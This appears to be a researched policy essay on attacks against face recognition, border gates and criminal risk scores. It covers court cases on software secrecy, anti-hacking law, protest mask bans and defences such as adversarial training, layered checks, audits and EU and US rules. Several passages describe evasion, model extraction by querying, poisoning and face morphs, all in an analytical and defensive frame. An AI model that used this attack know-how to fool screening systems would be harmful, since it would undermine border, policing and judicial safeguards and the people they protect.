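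In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that agencies claim far more secrecy than the threat of gaming justifies. Publication does harm only if the score depends on facts that are only loosely connected to what the agency cares about, and people can change those facts, know how the score combines them, and gain enough from the change to make it worthwhile.

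The most useful features are easy for honest people to display and hard for everyone else. A smuggler can remove an air freshener as easily as anybody else can, but people can't easily fake their age, which counts in the Public Safety Assessment. Many features lie in between. Cofone and Strandburg imagine an algorithm that treats a last-minute plane ticket bought with cash as a sign of drug smuggling. A smuggler could book two weeks ahead with a credit card, but that would leave a trail and might not suit the business.

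When an agency publishes how it scores people, some respond by behaving as the agency wants. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a borrower who starts paying on time after learning that late payments lower a credit score. The same could happen with the Public Safety Assessment, whose points are public, because a defendant who knows that a missed hearing adds points has another reason to attend.

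The amount of detail an agency publishes can also affect whether an attack is worthwhile. The traveller with a false identity described earlier, who valued entry at 10,000 euros, would gain on average only if the chance of success was above 35%. Publishing the gate's error rate for honest travellers would hardly change that chance, whereas publishing the face matcher itself might raise it, because a smuggler could then test a hundred stolen passports at home and pick the one that best matched the traveller.

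Cofone and Strandburg's argument applies better to risk scores than to cameras. They expect complicated models to be hard to game because a person would have to change many features together. That is hard to do by hand, but the software that computes an adversarial pattern adjusts thousands of pixels at once, and it works best with full access to the model. Cofone and Strandburg also expect few people to falsify the data, since most can't hack a database. But insiders can falsify data without hacking, as the false gang cards in Los Angeles show.

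They are more convincing about agencies' motives. An agency whose score depends on weak evidence has the most to fear from gaming, but it also has the most to hide, and it can use the threat of gaming as a respectable excuse for secrecy. As a compromise, they propose that agencies name the features in a score without giving their weights. The public could then argue about whether a feature belongs in the score, but this would be less help to somebody like Glenn Rodríguez, who needed the weights to show how much the error in his COMPAS file mattered.

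Their most debatable suggestion is that a lie can correct a bad score. Suppose a parole board wants to detain only violent people, but its algorithm predicts any new arrest. A non-violent prisoner who hides a drug addiction may then be released, as the board would have wanted. But a violent prisoner can tell the same lie, and the board cannot distinguish between the two.

### Should a system stay safe when its design is known?

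In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Security engineers have since applied the principle much more widely, because designs tend to leak and replacing a whole system costs far more than changing a key. A public design also lets outsiders find flaws before an enemy does.

A learned model fits this principle badly because it has no key. Anyone who obtains its parameters can compute inputs that it will get wrong. The owner can retrain it, but that is expensive, and inputs that fooled the old model may also fool the new one. In border screening, the closest equivalent to a key is the random selection of some low-risk travellers to search. Travellers can't predict who will be selected, even if the agency announces that it selects people at random.

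Keeping the numbers secret also gives a model only limited protection. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which researchers copied models behind the online services of Microsoft, Google and others by sending queries and recording the answers. The copies were more than 80% accurate and cost less than $3 each. A border gate doesn't let strangers send it thousands of queries, so copying its model would be much harder. But if its supplier sells the same face matcher online, an attacker can practise on the online version.

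It seems reasonable for an agency to publish what a system is for, which features it uses and how it performs in tests, while withholding the model's parameters and the names on the watchlist. The agency should still plan for the parameters to leak.

### What a defendant gets to see

The leading American case on secret risk scores began with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The risk assessment tool COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the assessment as one reason for refusing probation. Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison and five years under supervision.

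The report containing the COMPAS scores carried a warning that they were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). An expert for the defence testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis couldn't find out how COMPAS weighed his answers because its developer treated the method as a trade secret.

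Loomis lost his challenge to the use of COMPAS at sentencing by seven votes to none, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges may consider a COMPAS score as long as it does not decide the sentence. It also required written warnings to judges, including one that the developer has used trade secrecy to withhold how the score works. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

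The Wisconsin court thought that Loomis could at least check the answers that went into his score. That check has some value, but it wasn't enough for Rodríguez. A warning about secrecy doesn't help much either, because a judge who reads it still doesn't know whether the score is any good.

Fear of gaming is a poor reason to refuse a request like Loomis's, because he couldn't change his answers after he had been scored. Trade secrecy protects the developer from competitors, and a court can preserve that protection by letting a defence expert inspect the software under an order not to share it. In *United States v. Ellis*, a federal case about DNA evidence, the court ordered the software's developer to show its code to the defence.

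New Jersey's courts have gone further than Wisconsin's in giving defendants access to software, though the state's highest court recently became more restrictive. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), another DNA case, an appeals court set out a two-step test. The state must first show a good reason to protect the software, and the defendant must then show a "particularized need" to see it. Two years later, in *State v. Arteaga*, the face-search ruling mentioned earlier, the same court applied this test and ordered prosecutors to hand over 13 items. These included the source code and the error rate, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

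Arteaga won disclosure, but prosecutors said they couldn't supply the details, largely because an agency in another state had made the match, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. Police often borrow each other's search tools, but a court can order disclosure only from people within its jurisdiction.

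In *State v. Tybear Miles*, decided in June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court replaced the fixed list of 13 items with a case-by-case test. Miles was charged with a murder that no camera filmed and no known witness saw him commit. An informant identified a man in nearby footage by nickname and gave police an Instagram account. Police ran face searches on the profile photograph. One ranked Miles eighth out of ten possible matches, and another returned five pictures of him as its top five matches.

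The state called the search an investigative tool that it would not use at trial. The state's association of police chiefs, NJSACOP (2025), also argued that the search had played only a minimal role. The court unanimously ordered prosecutors to identify the tools and explain how police had used them. That information could point to another suspect or weaken the identifications that relatives and acquaintances made afterwards. The court postponed a decision on the source code until it had a fuller record.

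This seems a fair order of priorities, because a ranked list of other possible suspects will usually help a defence lawyer more than thousands of lines of code, and would reveal almost nothing useful to a future criminal. The second stage is harder to justify, since a defendant must explain why they need the secret material before they know what is in it. Miles accepted that he didn't yet know whether he needed the code. An independent expert who could inspect it privately and report to the judge might solve this problem.

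### Testing without permission

Courts see only the systems that turn up in cases. Researchers can look for faults earlier, but in the United States they have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Siva Kumar and colleagues examined two of its rules. One forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without permission or beyond the permission given. The other forbids deliberately damaging a computer by sending it code or commands.

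In 2020 American appeals courts disagreed about the first rule. Under the broad reading, a person could break it by using a system for a purpose that its terms of service banned, while under the narrow reading they broke it only if they got past a technical barrier. Siva Kumar and colleagues reached these conclusions about a paying customer of an online image recognition service with typical terms.

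| What the tester does | Access rule, narrow reading | Access rule, broad reading | Damage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| Extraction of the model or its training data | No violation | Possible violation | No violation |
| Poisoning | No violation | Possible violation | Violation |
| Exploiting a flaw in the surrounding software | Violation | Violation | Violation |

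In the table, evasion is the safest because the tester only sends pictures and the service only gives wrong answers. But the table covers only one American law. Someone who fools a real border gate with another person's passport commits an offence regardless of how the courts interpret the rules on hacking.

Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and in June 2021 it did. The case, *Van Buren v. United States*, concerned a police sergeant in Georgia who had searched a number plate database for money. The court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. The ruling was good news for researchers who break a website's terms, but it also means that an officer who sells a search may not break the federal hacking law, and prosecutors have to rely on other laws, such as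 those against bribery.

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy is useful, but the department can withdraw it and companies can still sue. The Supreme Court has left open whether a contract, without any technical barrier, can limit a person's access.

Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that strict terms of service deter university researchers, who read them and may drop a project, but not criminals, who won't read them. For the systems at borders and in courts, access is probably the bigger obstacle. A researcher can buy an account with an online face recognition service but can't buy time to test a border gate privately. Outsiders therefore depend on official tests such as those run by NIST and the Department of Homeland Security.

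### When the attacker has a good cause

Some attacks help the people whom a system watches. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) gives several examples. Someone might use extraction to learn whether a face recognition company had their photograph, which could help them sue. A photographer might alter pictures of a protest before posting them so that software can't pick out the faces. Attacks that reveal how a secret lending model works may be one of the few ways to find out whether it uses race. A defence that blocks these attacks therefore protects the system's owner from scrutiny as well as theft.

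Albert and colleagues also warn of an arms race. In their scenario, a government uses face recognition against a peaceful protest and the protesters put on masks. The government buys software that can recognise partly covered faces, so the protesters switch to patterned clothing and then to patterned glasses. The government then gives up on faces and identifies people by their walk or their irises. By then it has more intrusive surveillance than it started with, which it can also use on people who never protested.

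The first step is realistic, since Hungary passed a law in March 2025 that banned Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants with face recognition. The later steps are more speculative, as Albert and colleagues partly admit. A government may buy software that recognises people by their walk whether or not anyone has evaded its cameras.

One objection is that traffickers can use the same evasion methods as protesters. Albert and colleagues accept the technical part of this, writing that a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. If a supplier deliberately left a weakness in its cameras for dissidents, smugglers could use it too.

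But imperfect evasion is more useful to an occasional protester than to a trafficker. A disguise that works nine times out of ten may be good enough for someone who passes one camera on the way to a single demonstration. A trafficker who relies on it to pass a camera every day will probably be recognised within ten days. At a border, a trafficker may need to succeed only once, so the protester's advantage disappears. The case for tolerating evasion is therefore much stronger on streets than at borders.

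Since the software can't distinguish good attackers from bad ones, Albert and colleagues focus on who buys it. They want suppliers to check customers' human rights records and to refuse to strengthen systems for governments that use them against peaceful protesters. They also suggest tools that record how customers use them and shut down when they detect misuse. They acknowledge that similar promises have had limited success with commercial spyware. A government that one supplier turns away can usually find another.

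### Covering one's face at a protest

A government can also respond to masks by banning them, which is much cheaper than better software. Hong Kong did this in October 2019, during months of protest, with a penalty of up to a year in prison. Its highest court upheld the ban in December 2020, even for peaceful and authorised gatherings. The regulation's definition of a face covering includes paint, so the ban would apply to Adam Harvey's dazzle make-up.

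European rules vary in how much discretion they give the police. Germany's federal assembly law, which applies in states that have not replaced it, forbids demonstrators to dress in a way intended to prevent identification. That wording might cover patterned glasses, but it is less clear whether it covers a patterned shirt that leaves the face bare. Since 2019, it has been an offence in France to hide one's face without a legitimate reason at a demonstration where disorder occurs or is likely. The penalty is up to a year in prison and a fine of 15,000 euros.

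In England and Wales, a law from 1994 lets police in a designated area order people to remove items worn mainly to hide their identity. A protester who fears surveillance cameras can therefore stay masked until an officer tells them to stop. A government bill introduced in February 2025 proposed to make wearing such an item at a designated protest an offence in itself, with defences for health, religion and work.

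American rules on masks are mostly state and local. In 2004, a federal appeals court upheld New York's old mask law against a Ku Klux Klan group, reasoning that the masks added no message to the robes and hoods. New York repealed that law in 2020, during the pandemic. Nassau County, on Long Island, passed its own ban in August 2024, with exceptions for health and religion. The following month, a federal judge dismissed a challenge by disabled residents because they had not shown that it had harmed them.

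Health exceptions to mask bans are hard to enforce fairly, since an officer can't see why someone is wearing a surgical mask. A person with a weak immune system may have to explain their condition to the police in the middle of a crowd, or stay at home.

Officers also cover their faces, and California passed a law to stop them, including federal immigration agents. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked the ban for federal agents because the law did not apply to state police. That decision concerned unequal treatment of the federal government, so it doesn't settle whether a state may ban protesters from wearing masks.

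## What makes these systems harder or less worthwhile to attack?

An attack is worthwhile, on average, when *p·B* > *c* + *q·F*. A defender can therefore lower the chance of success (*p*), raise the cost (*c*), raise the chance of capture (*q*) or reduce what an attacker gains from one deceived decision (*B*). Harsher penalties (*F*) deter attackers too, but they also fall on people whom a system wrongly accuses.

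The traveller with the false identity expected an average profit of 2,500 euros. Any one of these changes would remove it.

| What changes | From | To | A defence that might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 35% | A fingerprint check after the face match |
| Cost of the attack | 1,500 euros | 4,000 euros | A signed chip, which rules out cheap forgeries |
| Chance of capture | 10% | 22.5% | Later searches of stored photographs |
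| Value of entry | 10,000 euros | About 5,800 euros | A new identity check before anyone gets a work permit |

Several smaller changes can together have the same effect. If the chance of success fell to 50%, the cost rose to 2,000 euros and the chance of capture rose to 15%, the traveller's expected gain and expected loss would both be 5,000 euros. Several mediocre defences may therefore be enough, which helps because the model itself is hard to strengthen.

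### Training a model on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. For each picture, software searches for the small change that most increases the model's error. The developers then adjust the model so that it gets the altered picture right. In symbols, they choose the model's settings *θ* to

minimise the average of max *L*(*f*_*θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), where ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

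The "max" is the attacker's problem from the camera experiments, and the rest is ordinary training. Searching for an attack on every picture takes a lot of computation. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, estimate that training a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one.

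Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cats and lorries. The attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a model that labelled 46% of attacked pictures correctly, whereas an ordinary model got almost none right. But their model labelled 87% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95% for the ordinary model.

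*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a 2024 paper by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, reports 74% accuracy on attacked pictures and about 94% on unaltered ones. The best ordinary models get nearly 100% of unaltered pictures right. The paper predicts that larger models and more data would raise accuracy on attacked pictures to about 90% at most, partly because some attacks change a picture so much that people also misread it. Even 90% would worry a border agency, because an attacker can choose a picture from the 10% that the model gets wrong.

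Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that a defence against attackers who limit the average change per pixel may fail against attackers who limit the largest change. An attacker who wears patterned glasses does not have to keep within either limit.

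### What a guarantee covers

Certified robustness replaces "we couldn't break it" with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. In one method, randomised smoothing, software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and takes the model's most common answer. If the most common answer has a share *p*₁ of the votes and the runner-up has *p*₂, no change smaller than

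*R* = (*σ*/2)·(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

can alter the winner. Here *σ* is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve. With *σ* = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, *R* is about 0.64. To measure a change, one squares the change in each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adds the squares and takes the square root.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) certified correct answers for 71% of pictures on ImageNet, a much harder test with 1,000 categories, against changes up to a size of 0.5. A pair of glasses that covered 6% of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and shifted each colour value there by 0.3 would make a change with a size of about 28, or 57 times the certified limit.

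Other methods suit printed patterns better. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal described in 2022, covers different parts of the picture in turn, placed so that at least one cover hides the whole pattern. If the answers differ, it adds a second cover to choose between them. On ImageNet it labelled 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly, and it could guarantee a correct answer for 62.1% when a square pattern covered 2% of the picture. A patterned shirt usually covers much more than 2% of a person.

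These results come from labelling pictures, so they are only a rough guide to face matching. They are also irrelevant to many attacks that people have carried out. A face morph really resembles both people, and a model that resisted every computed pattern would still produce the wrong score from a false police record.

### Should an agency pay for a robust model?

Lohn, like Raff and colleagues, looks beyond the model for protection, but for a different reason. Lohn thinks attackers are winning because finding a new attack takes fewer resources than retraining a model. Defenders should therefore assume that some part of the system will fail and build the rest to cope. In Lohn's example, a sticker makes a self-driving car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but the car stops anyway because its laser detects crossing traffic.

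Raff and colleagues argue that for most companies, attacks are too rare to justify the price. They compare the cost of ordinary errors with the cost of successful attacks. Suppose a normal model has accuracy *A*, a robust one loses *z* of that accuracy, and a fraction *a* of all cases are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, while attacks fool the robust model no more often than ordinary cases do. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having only when

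*z* < *a·A*

With 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of cases, it can lose at most 0.95 percentage points.

At a border, attacks are rarer, but a successful attack and an ordinary error do different amounts of harm. If one traveller in 100,000 is an attacker and the robust model loses one percentage point of accuracy, a successful attack has to be about 1,060 times as harmful as an ordinary error before the robust model is worth using. A terrorist's attack might be that harmful, but an attack by somebody who wants to overstay a visa probably isn't. If the model lost five points and still failed against a quarter of attacks, a successful attack would have to be about 6,700 times as harmful. Much of the harm from the lost accuracy would fall on honest travellers, who would face extra delays and questions.

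Raff and colleagues make an exception for governments, whose opponents include other states with large budgets, and for any organisation whose systems offer attackers a high reward. Border, police and court systems meet at least one of those conditions, so the paper's title poorly summarises its advice for them. Raff and colleagues advise such organisations to list the plausible attacks, strengthen the riskiest models and change the surrounding process.

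Researchers still disagree about how long a more robust model will help. Lohn wrote in 2020 that new defences might offer only a short-term advantage, while Raff and colleagues thought in 2023 that general methods were reasonably effective for images. Results on small images have improved since, but not enough for anyone to rely on the model alone. A robust model seems most worth buying for an unattended street camera, where little else would stop an attacker. An agency with a staffed gate could probably get more protection from a fingerprint reader than from a more robust model.

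Some simpler measures can make a system harder to attack. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring people to register before they can use it, and retraining the model every few months so that attacks computed against the old version stop working. They cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything. But a computed attack may still work after retraining, and retraining does little against attacks that don't need to be computed, such as wearing a hat or using a stolen password.

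### When two checks fail together

If an airport has two checks that each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1) get past both.

Now suppose that 900 of every 1,000 attackers are crude and 100 are skilled. Each check misses 1% of the crude attackers and 91% of the skilled ones, so it still misses 100 attackers, or 10%. Even if the two checks fail independently within each group, both miss about 83 skilled attackers, or 8.3% of all attackers. The skilled attackers are the ones the airport most needs to catch, but the second check stops only about 8 of the 91 who get past the first, while stopping nearly all the remaining crude attackers.

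In general, if each check misses a fraction *m* and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, both miss

*m*² + *ρ·m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 5.5%.

Two systems may fail together because their suppliers trained them on the same photographs or because both examine the same blurred picture. Even programs written by separate teams can fail together. In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, on a million test cases each and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An attacker can also target a weakness that systems share, since the techniques in Lohn's paper can produce a picture that fools many different classifiers.

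A second check is therefore more useful if it relies on different evidence, as fingerprints do for a suspected morph. A call to the court that recorded a conviction can likewise expose an entry that two databases copied from the same false file. People and software can also complement each other. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) found that combining one trained examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's gave better results than combining two examiners' judgements.

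It also matters what happens when the checks disagree. Suppose each check wrongly flags 1% of honest travellers and all failures are independent.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Honest travellers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop anyone whom either check flags | 1% | About 2% |
| Stop only people whom both checks flag | 19% | 0.01% |

Agencies often add a second check to clear people the first one flagged. That spares honest travellers, but it can't catch an attacker the first check missed.

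### What a human reviewer adds

Human reviewers can make many errors themselves, although officials often describe them as the safeguard against a machine's mistakes. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested reviewers on a system that Australian passport staff used to find identity fraud. The software searched a large database and listed the most similar faces, and a person decided whether any of them matched. Reviewers made errors on over half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specialist examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate.

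A machine's answer can also change what people think they see. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were, after telling some of them that a computer or another person had already declared a match or a mismatch. The label shifted ratings by one step on the scale toward the declared answer. The volunteers distinguished good matches from bad ones as well as before, but they required less evidence for a match when the label supported one.

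Police officers don't accept every alert, though. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition and could assess 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. Their review filtered out many errors, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped were the wrong person. The software has improved a great deal since then, so a modern alert deserves more trust, but that trust may also make officers less likely to notice the occasional false one.

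People checking for attacks are more likely to miss them when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching artificial images of cluttered objects, a task similar to baggage screening, missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airports already add images of weapons to X-ray scans to keep screeners practised and measure their performance. A passport office could do the same with morphed face photos.

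Judges seem to follow scores selectively. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly decided whether a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that seeing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, and Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of cash bail decisions. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that Kentucky judges overrode a recommendation of lenient bail more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate score.

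If a judge rarely changes a decision because of a score, falsifying the score gains a defendant little. But such a score is also of little use to honest people. The Wisconsin trial involved only one court. A falsified police record could also influence the judge directly, as well as through the score.

A human reviewer is most likely to stop an attack when they have evidence that the software lacks, form a view before they see its answer and have time to check. They must also be able to overrule the software without having to give more justification than they would for agreeing with it. When a disguise prevents a street camera system from recognising someone, there is no alert to review, so human review protects bystanders from false matches much better than it catches fugitives.

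### Logs and audits

An attack that succeeds today can still lead to an arrest later if someone keeps the evidence. A useful log records the picture or file the system received, the score, the threshold, the model version and the person who acted on the result. Investigators can then run a better detector on old cases. If a passport office searched its stored photographs once a year, and each search had an independent 10% chance of exposing a particular morph, the chance of finding it within ten years would be about 65%. In practice, the same detector would tend to miss the same morph each year, so most of the gain would come from changing detectors.

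An insider may try to alter the log. One protection is to store with each entry a short code computed from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry makes all the later codes wrong. Keeping a copy with another agency prevents someone from simply rewriting the whole log.

Raff and colleagues propose a digital signature for each training example and its label. If either changes, the signature no longer matches, and the developer can return to an earlier version of the data. This would reveal an intruder's edits, but not an invented ticket that a Connecticut trooper entered as original data. The signature would at least show which account made the entry, though not which officer if several shared a login.

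They also recommend checking a random sample of results thoroughly to estimate how common attacks could be. If auditors examine *n* random cases and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Finding none in 3,000 cases therefore supports a ceiling of about 1 in 1,000, but lowering that ceiling to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases. The calculation assumes that auditors recognise an attack when they see one.

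Keeping logs creates a target for theft. Intruders stole an archive of faces and movements from Perceptics and searched for one at Verkada. A street camera operator could reasonably delete, within days, footage of people who raised no alert, and keep records of stops for much longer. Deleting the footage would make it impossible to re-examine cases where the system missed a fugitive, but would leave much less to steal.

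### Limiting the damage from one wrong result

A defender can also reduce what an attacker gains by fooling the system. A false face match that only prompts an officer to look again is of little use to someone who wants a rival arrested, whereas an attacker could do much more with a match that automatically froze a bank account. Detroit limits the damage in this way by requiring police to have other evidence before an arrest. At a border, passing the check could let a traveller in without also serving as proof of identity for a job or a residence permit.

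Appeals help the victims of a false match or a false record, which reduces what a rival can achieve. They don't help catch a smuggler who got through, because the smuggler has no reason to appeal. An appeal works only if someone examines the original evidence, since rerunning the software on the same false file will give the same result.

The correction then has to reach every system that copied the error. Suppose a false conviction spreads to five databases and each independently has a 90% chance of receiving the correction. The chance that all five do is only 59%, and the next agency to search may find an uncorrected copy. Storing a link to the original record instead of a copy avoids this, but an intruder who changes the original then affects every system that links to it.

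Lohn calls preventing such cascades key to a robust design. A receiving system should store where each result came from and how certain it was, instead of turning a score of 0.71 into the word "match". It can also hold back an unusual change, such as deleting an alert for a wanted murderer, until a second official confirms it. If a model learns from new records, delaying training after the data is collected gives auditors time to remove false entries.

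### What European law requires

The EU AI Act turns some of this into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, suppliers must design these systems for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions. Robustness may involve backup systems. Suppliers must also address feedback loops in systems that keep learning and, "where appropriate", take measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks that extract confidential data. The article sets no maximum error rate.

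Which systems count depends on the list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* and on the Commission's examples in *Migration, asylum and border control management*.

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Live face search at a border crossing or on a street | Yes |
| Score for the risk a named traveller poses | Yes |
| Police tool that helps to estimate a person's risk of reoffending | Yes |
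| Tool that helps a judge interpret facts or law | Yes |
| Gate that compares a traveller with their own passport | Probably not |
| Morph detector in a visa application | Yes |
| Morph detector that checks travel documents at a border | No |
| Neutral summary of an asylum interview | Usually exempt |

The annex excludes software that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be, and the verification of travel documents. A passport gate, which morphed photos are meant to fool, therefore seems to be exempt from the duty to resist attack. The Commission exempts tools that write summaries because preparing a neutral text should not affect the decision. But the classification depends on what the supplier intends the tool to do, and a hidden instruction can make it do something else.

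The Act also requires human oversight. For face searches, the European Commission's *Article 14* says that at least two competent people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields in which governments mostly use such searches. Where the rule applies, the two people may include the system's operator, according to a recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya. If both know that the software has declared a match, that may bias them in the same direction.

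None of these duties applied to border, police or court systems in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national supervisors were late.

| Type of system | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New systems on the high-risk list | 2 December 2027 |
| Public authorities' systems already in use by then, if their design hasn't changed significantly | 2 August 2030 |
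| AI in the large EU databases, if in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The last date comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. The databases include the Schengen Information System, in which auditors reportedly found thousands of serious security problems. The system has to meet other EU security rules in the meantime, but it is odd that a system with known weaknesses gets the longest delay.

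Under the 2026 regulation, suppliers whose products fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, will also be able to satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting that Act's essential requirements. Article 15 lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity, so the protection this route gives against them depends largely on how thoroughly the product's security assessment covers them. The supplier would still have to show that the system is accurate and copes with ordinary faults.

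A standard could define "appropriate" for a street camera. By October 2026 the EU had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. also identify shortcomings in Article 15 and want the standards to bring its legal terms closer to those that machine learning researchers use.

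### What American federal agencies have to do

The United States has no equivalent law. Its main federal rules are in M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It calls AI "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Uses presumed to be high-impact include face searches in public places, many police uses and risk assessments of foreigners who want to enter the country.

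The memorandum gave agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place for such systems or stop using them. Agencies have to test a system before deployment and monitor it afterwards, assess its likely effects, train its operators and provide human oversight. People harmed by a decision should get a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The memorandum doesn't set a maximum error rate or require a system to withstand any particular attack.

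The rules have wide exceptions. They don't cover national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. An agency can also argue that a score is not a principal basis for its decisions, much as the government says that officers treat ICE's Hurricane Score as one factor among many. The Department of Homeland Security says that people cannot appeal that score, which is hard to reconcile with the memorandum.

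The memorandum doesn't apply to state courts or local police, so it doesn't cover a county judge who uses the Public Safety Assessment or a town that searches Flock's cameras. Any duty to protect those systems has to come from state law, local rules or the contract with the supplier.
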